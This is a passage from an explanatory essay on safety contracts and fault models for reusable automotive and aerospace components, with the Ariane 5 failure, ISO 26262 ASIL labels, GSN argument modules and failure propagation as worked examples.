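The combined system offers all of its components' guarantees. Its surroundings must meet all of the components' assumptions, except those that the components' own guarantees already satisfy. If the sensor's supplier guarantees data at most 40 milliseconds old, that satisfies the routine's assumption of 50, and the carmaker doesn't have to do anything more. If the supplier guarantees only 80 milliseconds, the two contracts don't contradict each other, but the combined contract still assumes that something else will prevent data aged between 50 and 80 milliseconds. Somebody has to notice that nothing in the car does this.

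Engineers can also derive the specification of a missing part from the specifications of the whole and of the existing parts. *Pacti* (2023) includes this operation, called the quotient, among its contract operations. For example, if the sensor uses 30 of the 50 milliseconds, the network has to deliver within 20.

**Refinement** is the condition for replacing one component with another. A contract $(A_2, G_2)$ refines $(A_1, G_1)$ if

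$$A_2 \supseteq A_1 \quad \text{and} \quad G_2 \subseteq G_1.$$

The replacement must not assume more than the old component did or guarantee less. A new routine that accepts data up to 100 milliseconds old and still leaves 1.4 seconds passes. A routine that leaves 1.45 seconds but needs data no older than 30 milliseconds fails, although a buyer comparing only the guarantees would prefer it.

Refinement works best when the guarantee describes a result and leaves the design open. In Graydon and Bate's example, a sensor reader's contract guarantees three redundant sensors. Designers can't later substitute a single, extremely reliable sensor without revising the safety argument, even if the single sensor is just as safe.

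Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) wanted a single model for functional and non-functional requirements, in which each component carries a set of contracts. Most safety claims are in ordinary language, however, so someone must judge whether one company's guarantee implies another's assumption. Conmy and Bate, in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, describe a program that needs secure communication and another that comes with evidence for one particular method. Someone has to decide whether this method is the right one and secure enough. They propose recording such decisions in a "safety argument contract", which explains how two slightly different claims fit together. They note that Part 10 of ISO 26262 recognises the need to manage mismatched assumptions but gives no guidance on how.

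### Strong and weak contracts

When a supplier has many customers, some conditions apply to all of them and others only to a few. Šljivo and colleagues therefore distinguish strong contracts, written $\langle A, G\rangle$, from weak contracts, written $\langle B, H\rangle$. Every integrator must meet the strong assumptions $A$ and gets the strong guarantees $G$ in return. A weak guarantee $H$ applies only where the integrator also meets the weak assumption $B$. An integrator who doesn't meet a weak assumption loses that guarantee but can still use the component. For example, the minimum memory that a program needs is a strong assumption, while its response time on a particular processor belongs in a weak contract. The supplier can write another weak contract for each processor its customers use.

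Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues, in *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, apply the distinction to the wheel brakes of an aircraft, an example from the aerospace guideline ARP4761. The braking system has to issue a braking command within 10 milliseconds of receiving the pedal signal. Their weak contract guarantees this under the following assumptions:

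- The control unit takes at most 4 milliseconds.
- The hydraulics component takes at most 4 milliseconds.
- Communication between them takes at most 0.1 milliseconds.
- The emergency mode takes at most 1 millisecond.
- The software runs on a named platform, and a named compiler built it.

The times add up to 9.1 milliseconds. If an engineer changes the compiler, the brakes may still respond in time, but the contract no longer guarantees it.

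They then add a watchdog timer. If no braking command has arrived 9 milliseconds after the pedal signal, the timer activates the emergency brake within another millisecond. They call such a simple and independent protective mechanism a "safety kernel". Its strong contract has no assumptions. The strong contract for the whole braking system assumes only that the timer and the emergency brake are sufficiently independent of the normal and alternate braking modes. Because the 10-millisecond limit no longer depends entirely on the normal path, the timing evidence for that path can be less stringent.

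Even a timer's contract should state assumptions about its power supply and the accuracy of its clock. If the clock runs 10% slow, the 9 milliseconds become 10 and the emergency brake engages after 11. Simple mechanisms have the advantage of needing far fewer assumptions, but they still need some.

Sljivo and colleagues derive the assumptions from a fault tree. For each event that directly concerns the component, they write a guarantee that the component prevents or minimises it. They then look further along the same branch for causes in subcomponents, connected components or elsewhere in the system, and turn these into assumptions.

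Turning causes into assumptions reverses the logic of the tree. Suppose the braking command is late if the control unit is late ($X$) or the hydraulics component is late ($Y$). The command is on time only if neither is late:

$$\lnot (X \lor Y) = \lnot X \land \lnot Y.$$

An "or" in the fault tree therefore becomes an "and" in the contract. With the watchdog, however, the brakes respond late only if both the normal path and the emergency path are late, so the contract must require just that at least one of them is on time.

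The tree didn't contain the platform or the compiler, so the engineers had to add those two assumptions themselves. This is a serious gap in a method for finding assumptions, because a new compiler is one of the most likely changes when a component moves to another product.

### Ariane 5 and the flight path of Ariane 4

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4. The rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby.

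Part of the software aligned the sensors before launch, when the rocket stands still in a known position. On earlier Ariane rockets, this function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that the launch team could restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Launch teams did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the software would stay the same as on the earlier rockets. The function therefore ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results had no use.

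One of those results was the horizontal bias, a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path the value stayed safely below the limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The conversion failed on the standby unit 36.7 seconds into the sequence, and on the active unit about 0.05 seconds later.

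The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The engineers had analysed the software and found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to keep the processor's load below 80%. They reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to test this reasoning. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

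Testing might still have revealed the problem. Engineers tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but never with the Ariane 5 flight sequence and trajectory. In simulations of the complete flight, software models replaced the two real units, partly because the project considered the units fully qualified by those equipment-level tests.

The false assumption was about the operating environment, but the failure occurred when an internal variable, the horizontal bias, went out of range. An integrator doesn't see that variable at the boundary. A useful limit there would have been a maximum horizontal velocity during the first 40 seconds of flight, which the trajectory planners could have checked.

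### Would a written contract have caught it?

The Board criticised the unit's specification for not stating the operational restrictions that followed from the chosen implementation. It wrote that such a "declaration of limitation" should be mandatory for every mission-critical device and would have revealed any conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. It recommended that engineers identify the implicit assumptions in all flight software and check them against the restrictions on the equipment, and that they include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

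Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, advocate a programming method in which every routine states the conditions its inputs must meet, called preconditions. For the conversion routine, they propose a precondition that the horizontal bias not exceed a stated maximum, which they think would "probably" have prevented the crash. A compiler could turn the precondition into an automatic check during testing. More importantly, in their view, any competent quality team would have checked the precondition against the new rocket and seen that it did not hold.

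Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, disputes nearly every step of this argument. The engineers considered an excessive value improbable, so they might never have written the precondition. The precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer propose is wrong, because it takes an integer as input, whereas the error occurred while converting a value to an integer. It also has no lower limit, so a large negative number would satisfy it and cause the same failure. An automatic check during testing would have found nothing, because nobody tested the unit with the Ariane 5 trajectory. Reviewers at the supplier would not have had that trajectory. An integrated system test would have exposed the fault without any change to the code.

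Jézéquel replied that the paper was much less ambitious than Garlington made out. Garlington is right that the precondition is faulty, even though two experts on contracts wrote it already knowing what had gone wrong. His objections are weaker against a contract at the boundary of the whole unit. If the unit's specification had stated a maximum horizontal velocity, the launcher team would have had to show that Ariane 5 stayed below it. They would have needed the trajectory to do so, and leaving it out, as agreed, would have left a visible gap.

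However, the same partners had already accepted that the margin was large, and they might have used the same reasoning to fill the gap. A written contract would have made finding the fault more likely, but someone would still have had to compare the number in it with the actual flight path.

### Can the list of assumptions be complete?

Even when somebody compares every stated assumption with the item, an unstated one can be false. In the decision routine for emergency braking, the calculation of 1.41 seconds relied on the unstated assumption that the closing speed is constant. If the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the closing speed rises from 15 to 15.7 metres per second in the 90 milliseconds before the routine requests braking, and the time to collision falls to about 1.34 seconds. Guarantee $G$ is then false even though the carmaker has met assumption $A$.

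Graydon and Bate argue that no method can guarantee a complete list of assumptions. Nobody can prove that a formal model doesn't oversimplify the world, and developers can't reliably list everything their software depends on. Which behaviours matter also depends on the system. Briefly suspending all interrupts may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, so a developer whose component does this may see no reason to mention it. Graydon and Bate describe the contracts of a reusable component as "guesses about what might be required", and reject methods that treat the list of assumptions as complete.

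They therefore want the integrator to check the listed assumptions, but also to search systematically for violations of unstated ones and analyse how the component could contribute to hazards in the new system. There seems to be no alternative, since only the integrator knows the system.

A longer list of assumptions isn't always better. Graydon and Bate write an example contract for the fuel gauge which guarantees that one task takes no more than 1 millisecond. The guarantee applies only if the code is compiled with a particular compiler without optimisation, runs on a particular processor with its caches disabled, and is not interrupted. They still mark it "informative only", because developers are unlikely to be able to state the conditions precisely enough for the timing evidence to hold in another system. If the contract did list enough assumptions to make the guarantee reliable, hardly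 any other system would meet them all.

One proposal is that every contract carry a statement of confidence and a status, such as "design target" or "confirmed". A buyer can then use a rough figure for execution time to help choose a component, without anyone mistaking the figure for evidence in the final safety case.

The best reply to the completeness problem is to claim completeness only relative to a named failure analysis, such as a particular fault tree. Sljivo and colleagues, who include Graydon and Bate, take this approach and accept that nobody can establish completeness in general. To check a contract, an engineer finds the event that corresponds to the guarantee and examines everything on its branch. Each cause needs a matching assumption, either for the cause itself or for the more basic causes beneath it. The engineer also looks for assumptions with no counterpart on the branch,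 which can mean that the contract needs revision or that the tree is incomplete. When Sljivo and colleagues added the watchdog to the aircraft brakes, the old contract was no longer complete relative to the new tree, and they had to revise it.

A reviewer can test a claim that a contract is complete relative to a particular analysis, but not a claim that it lists every assumption. Such a contract would have partly worked for Ariane 5. The engineers' analysis had identified seven variables at risk, and they left three unprotected, so the contract would have had to state the assumptions for those three, including the limit on the horizontal bias.

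But the Board also found that the Ariane programme had a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. In a fault tree drawn on that basis, the standby unit protects against a failure of the active one, because two random failures within a fraction of a second are extremely unlikely. A contract could have been complete relative to such a tree and still omitted the assumption that no shared software error would make both units fail together. A supplier who claims completeness should therefore name the analysis behind the claim, give its version and say which kinds of failure it did not cover.

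## What can be claimed about a component on its own?

The supplier of the power-steering motor driver described earlier might make three claims about it. The first is that the compiled program contains no recursion, meaning no function calls itself, directly or through other functions. The second is that the program raises an alarm within 25 milliseconds of a fault when it runs on a named processor. The third is that the motor driver is safe. The supplier can prove the absence of recursion without knowing anything about the car, and it can prove the alarm time for the surroundings it has assumed. It can't prove that the motor driver is safe, because that depends on the hazards of a particular car.

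### Facts, conditional properties and safety

An engineer can check for recursion by tracing which functions call which, and the result holds in any product that uses the same compiled program. The check is useful because recursion makes it hard to work out how much memory a program may need. Graydon and Bate write a contract for a similar kind of fact, with the assumption given as "None". The contract guarantees that a certain unit test plan covers two of the component's requirements. Engineers don't have to repeat the inspection behind this guarantee when the software moves to a new processor.

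Most facts about a component depend on its surroundings more than they appear to. Test engineers often test values at the limits of an input's range, because mistakes are common there. For the fuel gauge whose tank reads 50 when empty, they would test readings just below and just above 50. The same test plan misses the lower limit in a vehicle whose tank reads 130 when empty, so Graydon and Bate treat this kind of coverage as specific to the application. Another of their contracts guarantees, again without assumptions, that the sensor program writes to its working memory only in permitted ways. But the evidence they suggest is a mechanical check of the source code, which is convincing only if the compiler translates the code correctly.

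A fact about a component also applies only to one exact version of its software. Codethink points out that a single "not" added to an "if" statement can completely change what a program does, however large the program is, and that a change to the compiler can do the same even when the source code is unchanged. The supplier should therefore identify the compiled file by a checksum. If a source change leaves that file bit-for-bit identical, Codethink sees no need to repeat the tests.

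Most of what a buyer wants to know is conditional, like the alarm time. Graydon and Bate explain that only the compiled code on the target processor affects safety directly, and that companies rarely reuse compiled code from one system in another. An integrator who compiles the sensor program for a new microcontroller must rerun the unit tests, even if the source code and the test plan haven't changed. Until then, the supplier's test results are only a good prediction of what the new tests will show.

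Safety depends on even more of the component's surroundings. The fuel software has neither mass nor energy, as Graydon and Bate remark, and it can contribute to an accident only through the vehicle that relies on it. If a manufacturer used the same software for the water tank of a camper van, a wrong reading would only leave someone unable to shower. The supplier therefore can't tell which of its guarantees matter for safety until someone specifies a system.

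### What "developed to ASIL D" means

On a component sold out of context, an ASIL D label means that the supplier used the methods ISO 26262 recommends for that level, or justified using others, to meet requirements it had assumed. The label is useful information about rigour, but people read more into it because integrity levels have several uses. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* explains that engineers use a level to express how much confidence they need in a system and in each of its components, and also as a rough sign of how much confidence the evidence provides. When the hazards are assumed, nobody yet knows how much confidence the real car will need, so the label can only indicate roughly how much the evidence provides.

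Even there, the standard is imprecise. Its 2011 edition highly recommended control flow and data flow analysis for checking a software architecture against its safety requirements, but only recommended formal verification. The two analyses trace the order of a program's steps and the movement of its data. Graydon finds this confusing because they are themselves formal, and he thinks developers and assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a check was good enough. He also mentions anecdotes about companies that shop for lenient assessors, but has no figures on how common this is.

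ISO 26262 defines an ASIL by the requirements and safety measures necessary to avoid an unreasonable risk, not by a failure rate, whereas IEC 61508 associates its highest level, SIL 4, with between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per hour. The two standards and their counterpart in aviation don't share a scale, and Graydon adds that standards disagree about the meaning of words as basic as "safety" and "fault". A component developed to ASIL D therefore doesn't automatically have an equivalent grade in a factory or an aircraft.

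IEC 61508 also lets engineers combine two independent implementations of a function at one level to reach the next level. Graydon knows of no evidence that this is valid in every case where people apply the standard. Two implementations that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Two copies of the same program fail on the same input, as the two reference units on Ariane 5 did, so the second copy adds no protection against that failure.

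A more basic doubt is whether rigour of this kind produces safe software. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, observe that software in industries such as aviation has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. The record is a reason to keep following the standards, but a buyer can't use it to work out how much safer an ASIL D component is than an ASIL B one.

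A supplier can make the label more useful by attaching it to a requirement. Unlike "ASIL D motor driver", the statement "We developed the 25-millisecond alarm to ASIL D under the assumptions in chapter 3" gives the integrator something to compare with the car.

### How the component's argument joins the system's

Engineers often draw safety arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains. The SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) calls a claim a "goal" and a reference to evidence a "solution". A "strategy" is the reasoning that connects a goal to smaller goals, and a "context" gives the conditions under which to interpret a goal. The standard takes its six-step method for building these diagrams from Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at the University of York.

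A diagram of the safety argument for a whole car would be enormous, and no single company could draw all of it. Engineers therefore divide the argument into modules, and a supplier can deliver its own module with the component. The supplier marks some of the module's goals as public so that other modules can rely on them. An "away goal" is a claim that one module uses and another supports. SCSC specifies that an away goal includes the name of the module that contains the original claim.

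An away goal is enough if the supplier's claim is exactly the one the carmaker needs. Usually the claims differ slightly, or the carmaker needs several components to support one goal. The carmaker then writes a contract module, a short argument that shows how the goals in some modules support a goal in another. Conmy and Bate propose this safety argument contract for mismatched claims, and distinguish it from the assumption and guarantee that describe a single component's interface.

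For the power steering, the modules might look like this:

- **Carmaker's module.** The goal is "Wrong steering torque never lasts longer than 50 milliseconds." The carmaker marks it as a goal that a contract will support.
- **Motor driver module.** The public goal is "The motor driver raises an alarm within 25 milliseconds of a fault." The context is a named processor running at 200 megahertz. The supplier argues over each fault on its list and cites a timing test report for each.
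- **Monitoring circuit module.** The public goal is "The circuit removes motor power within 20 milliseconds of an alarm."
- **Contract module.** The carmaker's goal is at the top, and the two public goals support it from below.

The contract module must justify two claims, as a worked example in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) illustrates. The first is that the two goals are together sufficient, which here means that 25 plus 20 milliseconds is less than 50 and that every fault causing wrong torque also triggers the alarm. The second is that their contexts are consistent with the carmaker's. If the carmaker runs the processor at 120 megahertz to save power, the goals still fit together as worded, but the supplier's timing tests no longer support the 25-millisecond figure.

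SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) added explicit interfaces to modules. A supplier can publish a few goals and contexts while keeping the argument behind them private, and it can publish different interfaces to different customers. This protects trade secrets, but as with a certificate, the carmaker has to trust a claim whose evidence it can't see. Version 3 also allows two modules to support each other as long as the arguments aren't circular. They would be circular if the supplier argued that the motor driver is reliable because the monitoring circuit catches its crashes, while the circuit's maker argued that the circuit is reliable because the motor driver checks it at every start. Each argument would look complete in its own module, but neither reliability claim would have independent support.

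The notation can also record objections. A carmaker's reviewer can attach a challenge, such as "the processor runs at 120 megahertz", to the supplier's timing goal and cross out the goal if nobody can answer the challenge. Using the notation does not ensure that an argument is good, and Version 3 emphasises that engineers still have to review and challenge it.

Graydon and Bate suggest supplying at least two modules for each component. One contains the claims that an assessor can check once, such as the coverage of the test plan. The other is a template with gaps where the integrator must insert its own evidence, such as the results of running those tests on the target processor. This seems sensible, because an empty box in a diagram is harder to overlook than a sentence deep in a safety manual.

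### What the integrator still has to prove

Graydon and Bate would let developers reuse a component's argument if the requirement the supplier assumed satisfies the real one, the documented assumptions hold, and analysts find nothing else in the new system that undermines the evidence. Checking the documented assumptions is laborious but fairly clear, while the other two conditions are easier to get wrong.

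The property proved for a component may not be the one the car needs, as the motor driver's alarm shows. If a faulty sensor leads another program to request too much current, the motor driver delivers the requested amount and raises no alarm, because the measured current matches the request. The supplier's proof that the motor follows its instructions therefore doesn't establish that the wheels won't turn unexpectedly, which is what the carmaker needs to prove. The carmaker must show separately that the instructions are right. According to Conmy and Bate, a component's module will typically show that the component meets its specification, but only somebody who knows the system can judge whether the specification is correct.

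The system argument starts with the hazards, shows which safety requirements address each one, and then uses contracts to connect each requirement to the component properties needed to meet it. A contract has to cover a chain of events, since one component may cause another's failure, a third may detect it and a fourth may limit the damage. The contract must also show that the components' contexts don't contradict each other. If the motor driver's timing evidence depends on the processor's cache being off, and another program's evidence depends on it being on, both claims may be true, but the carmaker can't use both on one processor.

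Components can also interfere with each other through resources they share. If another program on the steering processor suspends all interrupts for 30 milliseconds while it saves data, the motor driver can't run and its alarm comes late, even though both programs passed their own tests. Graydon and Bate list several such effects, including one program using processor time allocated to another or overwriting another's memory. Engineers can prevent many of them by giving each program fixed shares of time and memory.

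Other interactions take place outside the computer. Graydon and Bate mention a car with separate systems for speed control and stability control. On a slippery road, the speed control may increase power to maintain the set speed while the stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Each system does what its contract guarantees. The designers may discover the conflict only after finishing both systems, and then have to add a requirement limiting the speed control whenever the stability control intervenes.

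### The objection that safety is emergent

In a passage Codethink quotes from *Engineering a Safer World*, the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that nobody can assess the safety of a single component in isolation because safety is "an emergent property". An emergent property results from how the parts of a system interact and doesn't belong to any one part.

Codethink rejects the SEooC for complex software partly because of this argument and partly because modern software is large and changes quickly. A typical vehicle may contain more than 100 million lines of code. Codethink estimates that in a system the size of Linux, perhaps more than 99% of the code has nothing to do with safety, and most of it has no design documents written for the intended use. The software changes many times during the product's life, and each change can invalidate earlier promises about its behaviour.

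Defenders of the method can accept Leveson's argument, because a supplier who claims a conditional property and leaves safety to the integrator isn't assessing safety in isolation. Conmy and Bate describe safety as emergent and still try to reuse evidence. Codethink, despite its more absolute slogan, accepts that engineers can make claims about an assumed context if the claims are equally conditional and somebody validates both the claims and the hazard analysis behind them again in the real product. On this point the two sides mostly disagree about whether the supplier's work is worth the effort.

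Hazards that arise while every component works correctly are harder for the defenders. Leaving these hazards to the integrator works only if the integrator's method can find them. Conmy and Bate use contracts to examine how failures contribute to a hazard, and they assume that any condition leading to a hazard arises from a failure "by definition". In the slippery road example, an engineer who checks the components for failures will find none. Codethink recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed to look for hazards in the interactions between components. An engineer lists the commands that each part of the system can give, works out when each would be unsafe, and derives constraints from the answers. For the car, one constraint would be that the speed control must not add power during a skid. Codethink considers STPA compatible with failure analysis, so an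 integrator can use both and still buy components out of context.

The reply also does not solve the problem of size, because the supplier of a general-purpose operating system may be unable to list all its assumptions. For Linux, Codethink's approach is more credible than an out-of-context assessment. Codethink would begin with one specific system, define the few things Linux must do in it, and test those through the interfaces that applications use. It would repeat the tests on old versions, such as the last 1,000 kernel releases, to see how stable the behaviour has been. It would also deliberately break the software to see whether the rest of the system can handle the failure.

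On the pace of change, Håkan Sivencrona, the Volvo Cars engineer who expects the SEooC to grow in importance, reaches the opposite conclusion to Codethink's. In the abstract of his talk for ELISA, he says the SEooC has simplified both the safety argument and the integration of components, and proposes to discuss its use for software that developers rebuild and test automatically after each change. That could work for conditional properties that a machine can test, such as the alarm time, but an engineer must still judge whether a changed component creates a new hazard in the car.

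Codethink's most practical worry is that if a supplier claims its analysis is sufficient for an assumed context, an integrator may skip the analysis for the real one. Pointing out that the claim was conditional doesn't prevent this. The Ariane 5 project made a similar mistake when it relied on earlier tests of the reference units.

### How much confidence survives reuse

Even when every claim has the right form, the integrator has to decide how strongly to believe it. Conmy and Bate give the example of a supplier who writes "Statistical testing provides us with 95% confidence" that a program never takes longer than 3 milliseconds. They would support this with arguments about the quality of the results, the engineers' skill in applying the technique, and the suitability of statistical testing for timing questions. If the program moves to a new processor, the arguments about skill and suitability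 still hold, but the results describe the program's timing on the old processor.

Statistical tests depend on the pattern of use as well. Bishop and colleagues report that the developers of DUST-EXPERT, the program that advises factories on explosive dusts, used such tests to show that it gave a dangerous result no more than once in 1,000 consultations. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers need $n$ random tests without a failure, where

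$$(1 - 0.001)^n \leq 0.05, \qquad n \geq 2{,}995.$$

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real consultations. If a new group of users handles dusts that were rare in the tests, the 2,995 successes support a much weaker conclusion, and the formula does not show how much weaker.

Graydon looked for a way of measuring confidence that could handle such changes. For components out of context, it would have to separate the differences between the assumed and the real system that matter greatly from those that hardly matter. He examined five approaches, including integrity levels, and found none ideal for every purpose.

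One approach is to assign a degree of belief to each possible failure rate. With the log-normal distribution, a common choice, the most likely rate is $e^{\mu - \sigma^2}$ and the average is $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ measures how unsure the experts are. The average is therefore $e^{1.5\sigma^2}$ times the most likely rate. Suppose experts consider $10^{-8}$ failures per hour most likely for a component in its original car, with $\sigma = 0.5$. The average is then about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$. For a new car, they might keep the same most likely rate but be less sure, with $\sigma = 1.5$. The average would then be about $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 20 times as high solely because the experts are less sure.

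This captures the disadvantage of an unfamiliar context fairly well, but the value of $\sigma$ is usually an opinion. Graydon describes a trial in which twelve experts estimated one system's failure rate, then revised their estimates after seeing each other's reasons. Three still gave a very high rate, and the averages of the others appeared to differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He warns that calculations based on such opinions can produce "superficially plausible nonsense", a phrase he borrows.

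Another approach counts how many of the reasons for doubt on their list engineers have eliminated, such as "3 of 4". This is simple, but the count means little unless the list is nearly complete, and a new system adds to the list. A component that scored 4 of 4 in its first car might score 4 of 7 in the next because a new compiler, a faster processor and colder winters each add a reason for doubt.

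Industry has had the same difficulty. A wish list by BAE Systems (2013) included a portable way to describe the assurance a component needs or has achieved. It gave only question marks for a candidate solution, and suggested that developers declare whatever assurance information they had as a workaround. More recently, the Eclipse Foundation has published a framework that estimates a confidence score for each claim about software and combines the scores into one for the whole release. That score may help a team compare its own releases, but it is a poor guide for a buyer, who can't tell from a single number which part of the confidence depended on the old processor.

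A component's safety argument is more useful if it records why each piece of evidence deserves belief. Graydon and Holloway (2015) found problems in the way safety arguments cite evidence and proposed an extension to Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to address them. McCardel, Holloway and colleagues warn in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* that labelling something as evidence doesn't make it special. Version 3 of GSN lets engineers attach a separate argument about confidence to any item of evidence or step of reasoning. For a motor driver's timing report, that argument would identify the compiled file, the processor and its clock speed, the faults injected and the people who ran the tests. An integrator with a different processor could then see that it has to repeat the measurements but can keep the test plan.

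## How is a component's failure behaviour described?

The contract for the emergency braking decision routine guarantees a timely brake request as long as the routine receives distance data no more than 50 milliseconds old. The contract does not specify what the routine does when the data stop arriving. That behaviour belongs in the fault model, which also gives failure rates where they are known.

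A fault model lists the faults that can reach the component from its surroundings, how the component reacts to each, and the failures it may pass on. An entry for an incoming fault to the routine might be "If no distance arrives for up to 100 milliseconds, the routine continues with the last closing speed. After that, it reports that emergency braking is unavailable." An entry for an outgoing failure might be "The routine may omit a brake request without warning." The carmaker needs both kinds of entry because a failure passed on by one component is an incoming fault for the next.

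*Architecture Fault Modeling and Analysis with the Error Model Annex, Version 2* (Feiler, Hudak and colleagues, 2016) describes a notation for adding both sides to a model of a system's architecture. At each connection, engineers declare which errors may pass through and which the component should contain. These declarations work as assumptions and guarantees that somebody has to verify. An error can start in a component, end there or pass through it, perhaps changing into another kind. In the braking example, short gaps in the distance data end in the routine, while long ones pass through it and leave the car without emergency braking.

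### Classes of failure

A sensor may fail because of heat, radiation, low power or a defect in its material. For the component that receives its data, the only effects are a wrong reading, a missing reading or no readings at all. Feiler and colleagues use this example to explain why many internal causes lead to far fewer effects at the sensor's boundary. This helps suppliers, who can publish the effects without revealing the design.

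Engineers usually sort the effects into five classes.

| Class | Example for emergency braking | How another component might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No brake request although a collision is close | The routine's regular "alive" message is also missing |
| Commission | A brake request on an open road | A second sensor sees no obstacle |
| Early | A request 4 seconds before a collision instead of 1.5 | The time to collision, calculated separately, is too long |
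| Late | A request with only 0.8 seconds left | The timestamp is old |
| Wrong value | A request for gentle braking when full braking is necessary | The value is outside its permitted range, or disagrees with another source |

A message can belong to two classes at once. For example, it can be late and contain an impossible value, though it can't be both early and late. Separating one missing reading from a complete loss of the sensor also helps, because the routine can keep working through a short gap but not a permanent one.

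*FMEA Fault Models*, a working list from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software, includes less obvious cases, such as several recipients getting different versions of the same message or a program running forever without finishing. The project also rates the importance of each entry. It gives a low rating to messages that arrive too early because this is "usually not a problem". That rating is reasonable for a distance reading but not for an airbag trigger, because a bag that inflates too early may already be deflating when the passenger's head reaches it. A supplier can list the classes without knowing the item, but needs to know the item to rate them.

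### Wrong values that look right

If a detector reports a distance of minus 3 metres, any receiver can reject it. The bit flip described earlier, which changed 20 metres to 84, is more dangerous because 84 metres is a plausible distance.

A parity bit would expose that error. It records whether a binary value has an even or odd number of ones. In binary, 20 is 10100, with two ones, and 84 is 1010100, with three, so the stored parity no longer matches. The receiver can discard the reading, which turns an undetectable wrong value into an omission. But if two bits flip and 20 becomes 116, or 1110100, there are four ones, so the parity is still even and the check passes. A supplier who describes wrong values as "detected" should therefore name the check and the errors it cannot detect.

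Lisagor (2010) uses a University of York teaching example to show how much detection matters. Two sensors measure the level of a hazardous fluid in a tank, and a controller closes the inlet valve when either sensor reads "full". The controller detects open and short circuits in the sensors. It ignores one sensor with such a fault, and shuts off the inflow if both have one. Detectable sensor faults can therefore stop the tank from supplying fluid only if both sensors fail. An undetected fault that makes a single sensor read too high is enough to stop the supply, because the controller closes the valve as if the tank were full.

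A single sensor that reads too low can't make this tank overflow, because the other one still closes the valve. If the controller instead closed the valve only when both sensors read "full", one low reading could cause an overflow, while one high reading would do no harm. The sensor's supplier can't know which design the customer will choose, so it should give separate failure rates for readings that are too high and too low.

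### Random, systematic and common-cause failures

A chip maker can calculate a rate for random hardware failures. Microchip divides these failures into permanent damage and "soft" failures that a reset can clear, such as a flipped memory bit.

A systematic failure follows from a mistake in design, manufacturing or operation, and happens whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Only a change to the product or process removes the cause. Software doesn't wear out, so all its own failures are systematic. Microchip describes systematic failures as "not mathematically predictable", which is why a fault model for software usually lists failure classes without rates.

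A common-cause failure affects several elements because of one event or root cause. Suppose two current sensors each fail on one trip in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same trip once in 100 million trips. But if 2% of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as a dip in the supply voltage, both fail about once in 500,000 trips:

$$0.02 \times 10^{-4} = 2 \times 10^{-6}.$$

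That is 200 times as often as the calculation for independent failures suggests.

A fault model should cover shared hardware causes and shared design causes separately. Microchip describes common-cause failures as random and says that only statistics can predict them. This fits a voltage dip, but a shared design mistake can also be a common cause, and the software error that shut down both reference units on Ariane 5 was not random.

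A sensor supplier may not know that the carmaker will install two of its sensors. It can still list what would disable every copy at once, such as low voltage, high temperature or an error in the shared software. The carmaker can then look for those causes in the car. One remedy is diversity, or doing the same job in different ways, such as sending a measurement as both an analogue and a digital signal.

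### Following a late message through three components

Fenelon and McDermid's Failure Propagation and Transformation Notation (1993) describes each component as a module, with expressions that connect failures at its inputs to failures at its outputs. Engineers include only the propagation they already know about, so they may have to rewrite other modules when one component changes. Wallace's Fault Propagation and Transformation Calculus, or FPTC (2005), allows more general rules, in which one symbol can stand for any failure and a variable can stand for a failure that passes through unchanged. Gallina and Punnekkat's *FI4FA* describes FPTC as a technique for automatically calculating a system's failure behaviour from that of its components.

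Consider three components in an emergency braking function. A network link carries distance readings from the sensor, a speed estimator calculates the closing speed, and the decision routine applies its 1.5-second limit. Their rules for a late reading are:

| Component | Incoming fault → outgoing failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network link | Late → late | The link forwards readings whenever they arrive |
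| Speed estimator | Late → wrong value | It divides the change in distance by a fixed 50 milliseconds |
| Decision routine | Wrong value → commission | If the closing speed is too high, a collision seems nearer than it is |

Suppose the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second, and the sensor measures the distance every 50 milliseconds. The true distances are 40.00, 39.25 and 38.50 metres. The second reading is late, so the estimator uses 40.00 twice and calculates a closing speed of zero. By the next cycle, the third reading has overwritten the second. The estimator sees a change of 1.5 metres and calculates

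$$\frac{40.00 - 38.50}{0.05} = 30 \text{ metres per second},$$

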